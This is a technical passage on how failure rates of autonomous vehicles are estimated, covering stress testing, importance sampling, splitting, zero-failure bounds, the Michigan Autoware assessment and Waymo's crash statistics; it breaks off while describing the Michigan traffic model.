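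*Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles* (Warner, Eddy and colleagues, 2026) applies adaptive stress testing to the planning software of a commercial self-driving truck from Torc Robotics. In the simulation, a vehicle cuts in front of the truck while the test program adds errors to the truck's estimate of that vehicle's position. Random errors caused no collisions in 2,000 runs, which took 26 hours. After 1,000 training runs, adaptive stress testing caused a collision in 94.6% of 300 runs. A diffusion model, which learns to generate many different dangerous error patterns, caused one in 3.1% of 300 runs.

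The 94.6% came largely from one kind of failure. Warner and colleagues warn that adaptive stress testing is prone to "mode collapse", in which every failure it finds follows the same pattern. Its collisions also required sensor errors that were much less likely than those in the diffusion model's collisions. A developer who wants a varied list of faults to fix may therefore learn more from the diffusion model, despite its lower score.

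### Why a search doesn't give a failure rate

The 94.6% and 3.1% figures measure how often a program trained to cause collisions succeeded when it chose the sensor errors. The truck's failure rate is instead the share of runs that would end in a collision under the errors its sensors make in normal operation. A counterexample shows that this rate isn't zero, if the disturbance can really happen, but not whether the failure would occur once a day or once in a million years.

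The number of different failures a search finds is a poor measure of how dangerous a vehicle is. Suppose a search finds 50 ways to crash car A, each with a probability of one in a trillion per trip, and only one way to crash car B, with a probability of one in 100,000. Car B is far more dangerous even though its list of failures is shorter. Norden and colleagues criticise falsification because it ignores probability and therefore often returns exotic situations that don't help engineers decide what to fix first.

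A failure may not be the system's fault. Of the nine collisions the diffusion model caused, Warner and colleagues judged four unavoidable, because the truck could not physically have braked hard enough, and attributed the other five to the planner. An assessor looking for faults to repair would want to separate the two groups, but a failure rate under the property "the truck never collides" has to count all nine, each weighted by its probability.

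### Why random testing is slow

The simplest way to estimate a failure rate, called Monte Carlo testing, is to draw disturbances from the traffic model, run the system N times and divide the number of failures by N. The estimate is unbiased (right on average), but the method is very slow when failures are rare.

For a failure rate P, the typical relative error e of the estimate is √((1 − P)/(NP)). Solving for N gives the number of runs needed:

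N = (1 − P)/(P e²), or about 1/(P e²) when P is small.

If the failure probability P is 1 in 10,000 and the assessor wants a relative error of 10%, the required number of runs N is about 10,000 × 100, or one million. A million runs would produce about 100 failures, and chance makes that count vary by about √100 = 10, or 10%. The assessor needs about 100 failures for this precision, whatever the failure rate. *High-dimensional reliability-oriented Shapley effects estimation* (2026) gives the general rule that estimating a failure probability of 10⁻ʳ with 10% error takes about 10ʳ⁺² runs.

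A million ten-second runs add up to 116 days of simulated driving, which is feasible on many computers at once. Safer systems take longer to test. University of Michigan researchers use a rate of three crashes per million miles for human drivers, and at that rate it would take about 33 million miles to observe 100 crashes. The assessor would also have to start again after a software update.

### Adaptive multilevel splitting

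Adaptive multilevel splitting breaks a rare failure into a series of less rare steps. If c(x) is the score of a run and a failure is a score below some final level L₄, then with three intermediate levels

P = P(c < L₁) × P(c < L₂ | c < L₁) × P(c < L₃ | c < L₂) × P(c < L₄ | c < L₃).

Each factor after the first is the probability that a run reaches a level given that it reached the previous one. If all four factors are 0.1, their product is 0.0001. Estimating a probability of 0.1 takes far fewer runs than estimating 0.0001 directly.

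Suppose the score is the shortest time to collision, and a failure is anything below 0.1 seconds. The assessor could proceed as follows:

1. Draw 1,000 runs from the traffic model and sort them by score. If the most dangerous 100 fall below 3 seconds, that becomes the first level, and the first factor is 0.1.
2. Discard the other 900 and replace them with copies of the 100 dangerous runs.
3. Make small random changes to each copy, such as moving another car slightly or having it brake a little later. A rule accepts or rejects each change so that likely disturbances remain more common than unlikely ones, and it rejects any change that takes the score back above 3 seconds. After several changes, the 1,000 runs are a fresh sample of traffic in which the time to collision falls below 3 seconds.
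4. Sort again. If the worst 100 are now below 1.5 seconds, that is the second level and the second factor is also 0.1.
5. Repeat until the level reaches 0.1 seconds, then multiply the factors.

The method is called "adaptive" because the results determine the levels, so the assessor doesn't have to choose them in advance. The method needs only one score per run.

With ten changes to each copy, this example takes 1,000 + 3 × 10,000 = 31,000 simulations. If the changed copies were independent, the relative error would be about 19%. Random testing would need about 278,000 simulations to do as well, about nine times as many as splitting. In practice, copies of the same run still resemble each other, which reduces this advantage. The advantage grows as failures become rarer, because the relative variance (the square of the relative error) increases with log(1/P) for splitting, rather than with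 1/P as in random testing.

Splitting can miss an entire kind of failure. If none of the first 100 dangerous runs involves rain, small changes to them may never lead to the crashes that happen only in rain. *From Research to Practice* (2026), a review of research on testing driving systems, reports that engineers in industry already use methods of this type but find them hard to apply when a scenario has many variables.

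### Importance sampling

In importance sampling, the assessor deliberately tests dangerous situations more often than they occur and then corrects for having done so. The disturbances come from a new distribution, q(x), instead of the traffic model p(x). Each failure then counts not as 1 but as a weight, p(x)/q(x), and the estimate is

P ≈ (1/N) × the sum of p(xᵢ)/q(xᵢ) over the runs that fail.

For example, suppose a pedestrian steps out in front of the car in 1 of every 1,000 normal runs, and the car hits one in ten of those who do. The true failure rate is 1 in 10,000. An assessor who makes the pedestrian step out in half of the runs raises the probability from 0.001 to 0.5, so each collision has a weight of 0.001/0.5 = 0.002. In 1,000 runs, the pedestrian steps out about 500 times and the car hits them about 50 times. The estimate is 50 × 0.002/1,000 = 0.0001, which matches the true rate.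 Random testing would need more than 500,000 runs to match this estimate's relative error of about 14%.

The ideal q(x) would produce only failures, in the same proportions as they occur in normal traffic. Nobody can construct it exactly, because doing so requires knowing the failure rate. Practical methods approximate it using failures already found.

A bad choice of q(x) can be worse than random testing. Suppose the car in the example has another fault that makes it crash when the car ahead brakes on a wet road, and these crashes occur in 1 of 10,000 normal runs. The true failure rate is then 2 in 10,000. If the assessor's q(x) makes the wet-road crashes ten times rarer, 1,000 runs have only about a 1% chance of including one. In the other 99% of cases, the estimate will be around 1 in 10,000, half the true rate. If a wet-road crash does occur, its weight of 10 raises the estimate to about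 1 in 100, 50 times the true rate. The method is still unbiased because these errors balance out on average, but an assessor normally runs the test only once.

Large weights are a warning sign. Corso and colleagues describe remedies such as limiting the weights or combining the estimate with one from random testing. But in most of the cases above, the assessor would see no large weights, so including some runs straight from the traffic model is a sensible precaution.

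### The 2019 OpenPilot estimate

Norden and colleagues combined splitting and importance sampling in their 2019 tests of OpenPilot, the driver-assistance system that crashed when the sun blinded its camera. Each run lasted up to ten seconds on a one-kilometre stretch of simulated highway. They counted a run as a failure if the time to collision fell below 0.1 seconds, so the count included both crashes and extremely close calls.

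A baseline of about 160,000 random simulations gave a failure rate of roughly 1 in 10,000. The vehicles averaged about 20 metres per second, so a ten-second run covered 200 metres, and the rate works out to one failure per 2,000 kilometres (about 1,250 miles). The 160,000 runs would contain only about 16 failures, so even the baseline has a relative error of about 25%.

Splitting alone reduced the variance of the estimate to as little as a tenth of that from the same number of random runs. Random testing was more efficient for events with a time to collision above 0.8 seconds, which weren't rare. The researchers then trained a generative model on the failures found by splitting and used it as q(x). It produced the most dangerous events about 1,000 times as often as random testing did. Even counting the runs used for splitting, the variance was about 100 times lower, so random testing would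 need about 100 times as many simulations for an equally precise estimate. The researchers also used the traffic model to rank the causes and found that a typical failure in rain was twice as likely as one in direct sunlight.

The reduction in the simulation needed is a more lasting result than the failure rate of 1 in 1,250 miles. That rate doesn't apply to OpenPilot as customers used it in 2019, let alone today, because the researchers tested a version ported to ordinary computers, without radar or driver monitoring, either of which might have prevented some of the failures. They could compare the rate only with makers' reports of how often a human driver took over, such as once per 11,000 miles for Waymo, and companies had no common standard for when a driver should do so.

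### The University of Michigan assessment

*Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I*, by Liu, Wang and colleagues at the University of Michigan (2026), proposes a more complete assessment in which independent testers put a vehicle through two black-box tests. A competency test checks specific skills, much like a driving exam. A "driving intelligence test" places the vehicle in continuous traffic and estimates its crash rate. *Part II* (2026) reports the results. The main system tested was the latest version of Autoware, the open-source driving system, in a simulation of the university's Mcity test site. The operating domain was urban driving in daylight and sunny or cloudy weather, with a speed limit of 30 mph.

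For the competency test, the researchers chose 14 skills. For each, they used recordings of real traffic to work out which situations occur and how difficult they are. For a vehicle cutting in, they extracted 11,701 examples and graded situations by how hard the following car would have to brake. A situation was medium-risk, for example, if between 1% and 10% of human drivers in the recordings braked that hard. The researchers left out trivial situations and those in which nobody could avoid a crash, and tested the dangerous ones most densely. They ran each case three times, and a single collision meant failing the skill.

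Autoware passed 6 of the 14, as Liu and colleagues' results show:

| Skill | Test cases | Runs ending in a collision | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responding to a vehicle cutting in | 36 | 0% | Pass |
| Following a vehicle | 40 | 0% | Pass |
| Responding to a vehicle drifting into the lane, same direction | 36 | 0% | Pass |
| Responding to an oncoming vehicle in the lane | 51 | 71.2% | Fail |
| Responding to a left-turning vehicle | 99 | 55.6% | Fail |
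| Turning left across traffic | 91 | 2.6% | Fail |
| Responding to a right-turning vehicle | 72 | 2.8% | Fail |
| Turning right | 37 | 32.4% | Fail |
| Responding to a person crossing away from a crosswalk | 33 | 78.8% | Fail |
| Responding to a person at a crosswalk | 50 | 0% | Pass |
| Entering a roundabout | 40 | 6.7% | Fail |
| Responding to a vehicle entering a roundabout | 74 | 46.0% | Fail |
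| Passing a stopped vehicle that partly blocks the lane | 84 | 0% | Pass |
| Obeying a traffic light | 40 | 0% | Pass |

The researchers chose difficult cases on purpose, so these percentages aren't crash rates. A system can also pass a test and still drive poorly. Autoware overreacted about 81% of the time when a vehicle cut in, and it usually waited several seconds after a pedestrian had cleared the crosswalk. Liu and colleagues measure this because sudden or excessive braking can cause a rear-end collision.

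They also attach a confidence level to each pass. This assumes that a car that handles one case will also handle similar cases, with a narrower range of similar cases when the case is harder. In their cut-in example, they set the probability of a hidden failure near a passed case to zero. The resulting confidence level measures how thoroughly the tested cases cover the situation, but it can't account for a fault that appears only in a narrow gap between tested cases.

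In the driving intelligence test, Autoware drove laps of a route with intersections and roundabouts among simulated human drivers, who crashed at nearly the same rate as real ones. Dangerous situations would have taken a long time to arise in ordinary simulated traffic, so the researchers used importance sampling at each moment of the drive.

At each time step, the test software considers what every nearby vehicle might do. It multiplies the probability that a human driver would make a given manoeuvre by the estimated chance that the manoeuvre would cause a crash. It then picks the vehicle with the highest total and makes its dangerous manoeuvres more likely, while all the others continue to drive normally. The weight of a lap is the product of the ratios from all its steps:

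p(x)/q(x) = the product over all steps k of p(uₖ | sₖ)/q(uₖ | sₖ),

where sₖ is the traffic situation at step k and uₖ is what the other vehicles do. Suppose a driver would pull out without looking with a probability of 0.0001 and the test raises this to 0.1. If the driver pulls out, that step multiplies the weight by 0.001. If not, it multiplies the weight by 0.9999/0.9, or about 1.11. Steps at which the software changes nothing multiply it by 1.

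Autoware drove about 3,500 laps in 936 hours of computing. It crashed an estimated once every 330 miles or so (3.01 × 10⁻³ crashes per mile), about 1,000 times as often as human drivers (3.00 × 10⁻⁶ per mile). The researchers gave Autoware the true positions of other road users instead of simulated sensor data, so the estimate leaves out perception errors. They also note that Autoware may not perform as well as commercial systems such as Waymo's, so the result doesn't show how safe robotaxis are in general.

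The laps exposed faults that the researchers hadn't designed tests for. In one small roundabout, Autoware replanned its path when another vehicle edged in, hit a software error and got stuck. This happened only when the two vehicles were in a particular relative position, which a fixed list of scenarios could easily have missed. The researchers reported the problem, and Autoware's developers fixed it. When Autoware had the right of way in a roundabout, it also failed to slow down for aggressive drivers entering, which caused several crashes. In another case, it stopped in the middle of an intersection because it predicted that a car facing a red light would keep going. Its prediction software ignored traffic lights, a limitation already documented in Autoware's manual.

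Liu and colleagues also tested a Tesla Model 3 running Full Self-Driving software version 12.5.5 on the real Mcity track. They tested two skills, responding to a left-turning vehicle and to a person crossing away from a crosswalk. Low robotic platforms carried a dummy car and a dummy child so that a collision would do no harm. The researchers attached only a precise satellite-positioning unit to the Tesla and used its readings to time the platforms' movements. They sent no information to the car and used no data from its software. The Tesla passed all ten cases, five for each skill, with at least one at every risk level.

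The ten cases show that outsiders can test a commercial car without the maker's help, and that this version stopped safely in all of them. They also provide some evidence that the Tesla handles these skills better than Autoware. If the Tesla had crashed as often in each case as Autoware did in simulation, its chance of passing all ten would have been less than 1 in 100,000. But a car that fails one in 20 such cases would still pass all ten about 60% of the time. The test covered only two of the 14 skills, at about 20 mph, and gave no crash rate. Liu and colleagues describe the track tests as a demonstration of feasibility, not a comprehensive assessment.

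### Comparing different systems

An adversarial test changes with the system it is designed to defeat, so two vehicles may in effect take different tests. Weng, Castillo and colleagues (2022) argue in *On the Comparability and Optimal Aggressiveness of the Adversarial Scenario-based Safety Testing* that this can make the results impossible to compare.

They prove a theorem about test methods that cover the same situations but try them in a different order or with different frequencies. If the system under test could be anything at all, with every possible system equally likely, then no such method finds failures faster than another on average:

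Σ P(g | f, m, A) = Σ P(g | f, m, B), where both sums run over every possible system f.

Suppose a robot fails in exactly one of ten situations, which varies from robot to robot and is equally likely to be any of the ten. Testing the situations without repeats takes 5.5 runs on average to find the failure, whatever the order, so there is no reason to test any particular one first.

Real vehicles are more predictable than that. A car that hits a pedestrian who steps out 12 metres ahead will probably also hit one who steps out at 11 metres, and search methods depend on such regularities. Weng and colleagues accept that adaptive methods work on real systems, because those systems aren't black boxes in the theorem's strict sense. The theorem does show that a method that works on one vehicle may fail on a very different one. Weng and colleagues cite evidence that high-risk scenarios from human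 crash records don't always challenge automated vehicles.

Weng and colleagues also question the usual ways of ranking how aggressive tests are, such as by the size of the disturbances or the share of runs that fail. A robot can pass a test that is more aggressive by these measures and still fail a milder one. A car might brake immediately for a vehicle that swerves sharply in front of it but react too late to one that drifts in slowly. They propose comparing the sets of starting states from which the robot stays safe under each test. Test A is more aggressive than test B only if the safe set for A lies entirely inside the safe set for B. If each set contains states that the other lacks, neither test is more aggressive. They apply this definition to vehicle software and to Cassie, a two-legged robot that has to keep walking while the testers push it.

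Importance sampling makes vehicles easier to compare because the weights convert every result back to the same traffic model. Two cars can face quite different dangers during the driving intelligence test and still receive comparable crash rates. The precision of those rates may differ, however, because Liu and colleagues' software identifies dangerous manoeuvres using a model of a human driver in place of the vehicle under test. If a vehicle fails where a human would have no trouble, the software may not make those situations much more common than they are in normal traffic, and the estimate will need many more laps. An assessor who compares two vehicles should therefore publish the margin of error for each one, since the same number of laps may not give equally reliable results.

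## What a run of tests without a failure can prove

The University of Michigan researchers could estimate Autoware's crash rate because Autoware crashed during testing. A safer vehicle may complete every run without a failure. Dividing zero failures by the number of runs then gives a failure rate of zero, which is almost certainly wrong. However, a clean record still puts an upper limit on the failure rate.

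### The zero-failure bound

Let ε be a failure probability per run. A system that fails with probability ε passes one run with probability 1 − ε, and passes N independent runs with probability (1 − ε)ᴺ. A worse system is even less likely to pass them all. An assessor who wants the chance of passing such a system to be at most β needs

(1 − ε)ᴺ ≤ β.

Taking logarithms and dividing by ln(1 − ε), which is negative and so reverses the inequality, gives

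N ≥ ln β / ln(1 − ε).

For ε = 0.001 and β = 0.01, the required number of runs is ln(0.01) / ln(0.999) = −4.60517 / −0.0010005, or 4,602.9. An assessor who sees 4,603 runs without a failure can therefore state with 99% confidence that the system fails less than once in 1,000 runs.

When ε is small, N is about 3/ε for 95% confidence and 4.6/ε for 99%. Moving from 95% to 99% confidence therefore takes about 50% more runs, while making ε ten times smaller takes ten times as many.

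"99% confidence" means that a system worse than the limit would have had at most a 1% chance of passing. It is not the probability that the system is good enough. If 1,000 developers each submit a system that fails slightly more than once in 1,000 runs, about ten will pass even though all of them are too dangerous. The assessor also has to fix N in advance, because restarting the count after every failure until N runs in a row finish without one would let any imperfect system pass eventually.

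### From runs to road miles

*Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, RAND Corporation, 2016) applies this bound to driving by treating each mile as a run. The US had 1.09 traffic deaths per 100 million miles driven in 2013. With ε = 1.09 × 10⁻⁸ and β = 0.05, the formula requires about 275 million miles without a death. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 mph would need 12.5 years to cover that distance.

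That record would show only that the cars are no worse than human drivers. Proving an improvement takes far more driving, as Kalra and Paddock's results show:

| Event | Human rate per 100 million miles | Failure-free miles to show a rate no higher | Miles to show a rate 20% lower |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death | 1.09 | 275 million | 11 billion |
| Reported injury | 77 | 3.9 million | 161 million |
| Reported crash | 190 | 1.6 million | 65 million |

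The last column comes from the formula

n = λ × ((1.645 + 0.842) / (H − λ))²,

where H is the human rate and λ is the car's true rate. The 1.645 corresponds to 95% confidence, and the 0.842 to an 80% chance that the test detects the improvement if it is real. Over 11.3 billion miles, human drivers would cause about 124 deaths and a car that is 20% safer about 99. Chance alone moves the car's count by about √99, or 10, so a gap of 25 deaths is just large enough to stand out. If the car is only 5% safer, the gap is much smaller and the test takes 215 billion miles.

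The formula uses a normal approximation, which works only when the expected number of deaths is fairly large. For a car that is 90% safer than human drivers, it gives about 70 million miles, which is too low, because even a car that never kills anyone needs 275 million. *Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) criticises RAND, Mobileye and Volvo for using this approximation with few crashes. An exact calculation for the same car gives about 435 million miles with no more than one death. A large improvement is therefore much easier to prove than a small one, although 435 million miles is still a lot of driving for a pre-release test.

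The human death rate used as a benchmark also changes over time. Kalra and Paddock note that the US traffic death rate fell from 1.73 per 100 million miles in 1994 to 1.09 in 2013, mostly because vehicles became safer.

### The arguments of 1993

Aerospace engineers had met the same obstacle more than 20 years earlier. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Butler and Finelli argued that no statistical method could establish the failure rates required of life-critical software, because the testing would take far too long. *Bringing AI to Autonomous Systems* (Sifakis, 2026) gives the requirement for safety-critical systems as around one failure in 100 million hours. By the zero-failure bound, showing this with 95% confidence takes 300 million hours without a failure, or 34,000 years of continuous testing on one machine. Human driving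 is a looser standard, since 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles is one death in about 3.7 million hours at 25 mph.

Butler and Finelli also rejected the idea that engineers could get around the problem by running several separately written versions of a program and letting them outvote a faulty one. Two versions that each fail once in 10,000 hours would fail together once in 100 million hours if their failures were independent. But programmers tend to find the same parts of a problem hard, and showing that two versions fail independently at such low rates takes as much testing as proving the original claim.

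The other approach uses reliability growth models, which extrapolate from the way failures become rarer as engineers fix faults. In *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing*, Zhao, Robu and colleagues (2019) fitted such models to the 528 times a human driver took over from a Waymo test car. The models were useful for predicting the distance to the next takeover, with a median prediction of 7,000 to 8,000 miles. Zhao and colleagues still advise against using them to judge whether a vehicle meets a strict safety requirement, because the latest software change may have broken the trend and nobody would know until the next failure.

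Littlewood and Strigini made a Bayesian argument in the same year. Suppose an assessor has no reason to favour any failure rate over another, and the system has run for t hours without a failure. The probability that it will run for another s hours without one is

t / (t + s).

After 1,000 hours of testing without a failure, the chance of another 1,000 hours without one is only 50%. An assessor who wants 99.9% confidence that the next 1,000 hours will be failure-free needs nearly a million failure-free hours first. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* cites Littlewood and Strigini together with IEC 61508, an industrial safety standard. The standard highly recommends statistical testing for the most critical software but states that such testing can hardly demonstrate extremely high reliability.

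Ladkin (2025) complains in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety* that Kalra and Paddock mention neither 1993 paper. The 1993 papers are about testing alone, however, so an assessor can still start from other evidence, count less severe events, or wait for a very large fleet to accumulate miles.

### Starting from other evidence

An assessor usually has some evidence about a vehicle's safety before a road test begins. The maker may have run millions of simulations, or fitted a simple emergency-braking system that engineers can verify by conventional means. Bayesian inference can combine this evidence with the test results, but it normally requires a complete probability distribution over possible failure rates, which few assessors could justify.

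Zhao and colleagues use a method called conservative Bayesian inference, which asks for much less. The assessor states only a design goal g and the probability θ, before road testing, that the car meets it. Many distributions fit those two numbers, and the method picks the one that gives the least confidence in the final claim. With no deaths, the worst case is a car that either just meets its goal or is very slightly worse than the claimed limit ε. For 95% confidence, the miles needed are then roughly

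n = ln(19(1 − θ)/θ) / (ε − g),

where 19 is the odds that correspond to 95%.

Zhao and colleagues set ε to the human death rate and the goal, g, to a rate 100 times lower. An assessor who starts out 90% confident that the car meets this goal needs 69 million death-free miles, a quarter of Kalra and Paddock's figure, while one who starts out only 10% confident needs 476 million.

The saving is smaller than it looks. An assessor who is 90% sure that a car is 100 times safer than human drivers is already at least 90% sure that it is at least as safe, so 69 million miles of driving raise that second confidence by at most five percentage points. Justifying the initial 90% is the harder task, and Zhao and colleagues say that how to support such strong beliefs is an unsolved question.

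With the same prior belief, a single death raises the distance their formula requires from 69 million miles to about 1.6 billion. The worst case now includes the possibility that a car that meets its goal is nearly perfect, with one death in 10¹⁵ miles. A death would be extremely unlikely for such a car, so under this assumption it is strong evidence that the car missed its goal. An assessor who could rule out near-perfection would need fewer miles.

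In *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, Salako and Muhammad (2026) show that a cautious prior doesn't make up for poor records. In their example, a safety monitor makes 50,000 decisions about whether to intervene, of which two are needless interventions and two are missed hazards. A log that records only "four errors" doesn't distinguish between the two kinds, and they find that even conservative use of such logs can lead to dangerously optimistic conclusions. They also describe a more practical use of the method, "confidence bootstrapping", developed by Bishop and colleagues. An operator starts with a small fleet, which limits the harm if the cars are worse than expected, and each period of safe driving supports a somewhat larger deployment.

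### Waymo's road record

The robotaxi company Waymo has the largest record of driverless operation. It reports that by the end of June 2026 its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. That is close to Kalra and Paddock's 275 million miles.

To compare its cars with human drivers, Waymo takes its own crashes from the reports that companies must file with the US road-safety regulator, and counts them regardless of who was at fault. The human benchmark comes from police reports and mileage estimates for passenger vehicles in the same counties. It covers only surface streets, because Waymo has driven few miles on freeways. Waymo weights the benchmark towards the parts of each city where its cars drive most, since busier areas have more crashes.

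Waymo shows its confidence intervals as charts. An exact Poisson calculation from its rounded totals, with the human rate treated as known, gives the intervals below:

| Outcome | Crashes expected of human drivers | Waymo's crashes | Reduction | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% | 79–85% |
| Airbag deployment in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 82% | 77–85% |
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% | 85–99% |

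Chance can't explain differences this large, so any serious doubt has to be about the benchmark. Waymo raises the human injury rate because an estimated 32% of injury crashes never reach the police. Without this correction, the reduction in injury crashes would still be about 74%. The other two benchmarks have no such correction, which probably makes human drivers look better than they are. But Waymo counts a crash as serious only once it has the police report, so its count of three serious crashes could rise.

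Koopman and Widen (2024) raise a harder problem with human benchmarks in *Breaking the Tyranny of Net Risk Metrics for Automated Vehicle Safety*. The average human-driven car in their example is 12 years old and lacks modern safety equipment. A new robotaxi might therefore have fewer crashes thanks to automatic emergency braking, even if its software drives worse than a person would in the same car. Waymo and the reinsurer Swiss Re partly addressed this problem in a study of insurance claims. Over 25 million miles, Waymo had 90% fewer bodily-injury claims than human drivers of cars from model years 2018 to 2021, and 92% fewer than human drivers overall, so newer equipment explains little of the gap.

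The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by US insurers, made an independent comparison in *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), which covers about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024. The researchers removed duplicate reports and incidents that weren't real crashes, then judged which of the rest a reasonable person would have reported to the police. Waymo had 64 such crashes, 68% fewer per mile than human drivers, and its injury crash rate was 81% lower. Chance variation in the 64 crashes gives the 68% figure an interval of roughly 59% to 75%, which doesn't include the uncertainty in judging what people would report. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) handles that uncertainty by setting an upper and a lower limit on which crashes were reportable.

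IIHS's 81% reduction is close to Waymo's own 82%, and to the 80% that Waymo's researchers found after only 7.1 million miles. The agreement is good evidence that Waymo's cars injure fewer people than human drivers do on the surface streets where the cars operate. It isn't evidence about other companies, which don't have to publish their mileage. According to IIHS, nobody can calculate their crash rates.

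The totals also combine crash types with different results. Waymo had 96% fewer injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections but only 48% fewer front-to-rear crashes. It had nine head-on crashes in which an airbag deployed, against an expected 13, but that difference isn't statistically significant. City figures need the most care. Waymo lists a 100% reduction in serious crashes in Atlanta, where it had none. Human drivers would have had about two over the same 8.6 million miles, so an average driver would have about a 15% chance of having none.

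### Deaths

Waymo's record doesn't yet show whether its cars cause fewer deaths than human drivers. Waymo includes deaths in its figure for serious crashes but doesn't report them separately, because it has driven too few miles for a statistically significant comparison. At the 2013 national rate, human drivers would cause about three deaths in 271 million miles. Even a record of no deaths over that distance would fall just short of showing with 95% confidence that the cars are as safe as human drivers.

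The usual reply is to treat less severe crashes as a proxy for fatal ones. If serious crashes fall by 95%, deaths should fall too, unless the remaining crashes are unusually deadly. Taking the national death rate as a rough guide, about three of the 58 serious crashes expected of human drivers would be fatal. All three of Waymo's serious crashes would have to be fatal to match that number, which would make them about 19 times as deadly as human drivers' serious crashes. That seems unlikely, but three crashes are too few to measure how deadly Waymo's serious crashes are.

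Waymo has also simulated its software in reconstructions of fatal human crashes in Chandler, Arizona. The software avoided all of the crashes when it replaced the driver who started them, and 82% of them when it replaced the other driver. These results are useful evidence about the situations in which human drivers have fatal crashes, but they can't reveal a new kind of fatal crash that only an automated car would cause.

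Koopman and Widen doubt that injury rates are a good proxy for death rates. Every car in a fleet runs the same software, so a defective update or a power cut that disables traffic lights could cause many severe crashes at once. Years of low injury rates are reasonable evidence that ordinary driving by these cars will kill fewer people, but they would give little warning of a rare failure across a whole fleet.

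### A rate and a region

The results so far all concern how often a system fails, but an assessor may also want to know in which situations it fails. Two delivery robots might each collide once in 10,000 trips, one at random and the other only when someone approaches quickly from the right. The operator of the second robot could avoid most of the danger by changing its route.

Weng and colleagues (2021) look for a set of safe states instead of a failure rate. A state lists the positions and speeds of everything in the test. A set of states is safe if it contains no collisions and a system that starts anywhere in it always stays in it. No finite number of tests can prove this for a continuous range of states, so Weng and colleagues define an "almost safe" set. They cover the set with small boxes of size δ and start the runs from the boxes' centres.

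Here, ε is an upper limit on the probability of randomly drawing a centre point from which the system's next step takes it outside the boxes. If the N starting points are independent, no run reaches a collision, and N is at least as large as the zero-failure bound requires, the assessor can claim an almost safe set with confidence 1 − β.

Although the formula is the same, this ε is not a crash rate per mile. It concerns the probability that the system leaves the set in one step from a starting point, with no distance involved. That probability depends on how the assessor draws the starting points, not on how often those states occur in traffic. Leaving the set also isn't the same as crashing, because the system may move into a state that the assessor hasn't classified yet. An ε of 0.001 therefore doesn't mean one crash in 1,000 miles or in 1,000 trips.

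Weng and colleagues find the set by beginning with every state that isn't a collision. When a run ends in a collision, they remove its starting state and any other state known to lead there. When a run reaches a new state not marked as unsafe, they add it. They stop once enough runs in a row leave the set unchanged (2,302 for ε = 0.001 and β = 0.1).

They tried this on two simulated robots, each with a collision-avoidance rule that had its own theoretical safe region. The tests showed that these regions were too large. Robots moving towards each other needed a wider gap than the theory required, partly because the theory assumed continuous control while the software acted only every tenth of a second. A collision rate alone would not have shown where the theory was wrong.

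The region can also be used to estimate a collision rate. After 5,250 runs on average, the states outside the safe set made up 1.078% of all non-collision states. Ordinary random testing gave a collision rate of 1.089% after 50,000 runs. The two figures are close because the starting states were spread evenly. In real traffic, a car might spend a thousandth or a tenth of its time in the same unsafe region, and its failure rate would differ accordingly. The robots' state had six dimensions, and the method becomes impractical as more are added because the number of boxes grows exponentially.

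### Assumptions behind the bounds

The bounds in this section require independent runs, test conditions drawn from real use, and a system that doesn't change.

Repeated tests are often less independent than they look. If an assessor's 4,603 runs without a failure consist of 46 situations that a simulator replays almost identically about 100 times each, they provide only 46 independent results. The formula then gives an upper limit on the failure probability of about 9.5% instead of 0.1%. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) shows that if the assessor has any doubt about independence, a very long record without a failure eventually reduces confidence in the system, because it starts to suggest repeated tests more than a reliable system. A few scattered failures can restore confidence by showing that the runs differ.

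Conditions that the tests leave out can matter more than the number of runs. Suppose a car passes 4,603 runs in dry weather but will spend a tenth of its time in rain. Based on these tests, its failure rate could be as high as 0.1% in dry weather and 100% in rain, so the upper limit on its overall failure rate is just over 10%. More dry runs will never bring that limit below 10%. An assessor who tests some conditions more often than they occur has to correct for this, as importance sampling does. The same reasoning applies to Waymo, which operates in cities with hardly any snow.

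Strictly speaking, runs without a failure are evidence only about the software version tested, as *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) points out. Waymo nevertheless combines the miles from all its releases, because separating them would leave too few miles for each release. The combined figure measures the service's record fairly, but it is slow to reveal a decline in safety. If a new release had injury crashes as often as human drivers do, its first million miles would add about four crashes to the 183.

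## When a good test result does not carry over to real operation

A vehicle can do well in every test and still do badly on the road. The simulator may misrepresent the traffic or the vehicle, the makers may have tuned the vehicle to the test, or the software may have changed since testing. More test runs won't reveal these problems, because every run shares them.

### A precise estimate of the wrong rate

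Importance sampling gives an unbiased failure rate for the traffic model, not for real traffic. Let p̂ be the model's distribution of disturbances and f̂ the simulated vehicle's response, with p and f for the real ones. As the number of runs grows, the estimate approaches

P̂ = E[1{f̂(x) violates ψ}], with x drawn from p̂(x).

The assessor wants to know P, the same average with the real f and p.

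More runs bring the estimate closer to P̂ but do not narrow the gap between P̂ and P. In the earlier crossing example, a pedestrian stepped out in 1 of every 1,000 runs and the car hit one in ten of them, so the failure rate was 1 in 10,000. Suppose that real pedestrians step out in 1 of every 200 crossings, and that the real car, with worn tyres, hits two in ten. The true rate is then 1 in 1,000. A million simulated runs would produce a narrow confidence interval around 1 in 10,000, which is a tenth of the true rate.

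A simulator can miss failures that happen in reality, which can let an unsafe car onto the road, or it can produce failures that don't happen in reality, which wastes engineers' time. *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues, 2026) calls the first error false confidence and the second a false alarm.

### The Michigan assessment's traffic model

To estimate Autoware's crash rate, Liu and colleagues at the University of Michigan needed simulated drivers who crash about as often as real ones. Recordings of ordinary traffic contain too few crashes to learn from, so the researchers built human error into the model. At each moment, every simulated driver has a small probability of ignoring one of the six nearest vehicles for a while. The researchers ran the simulation, compared the frequency of each type of crash with real statistics, and scaled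 the probability of each kind of error by a factor of between 0.5 and 2. They repeated this until the simulated crashes closely matched the real ones.

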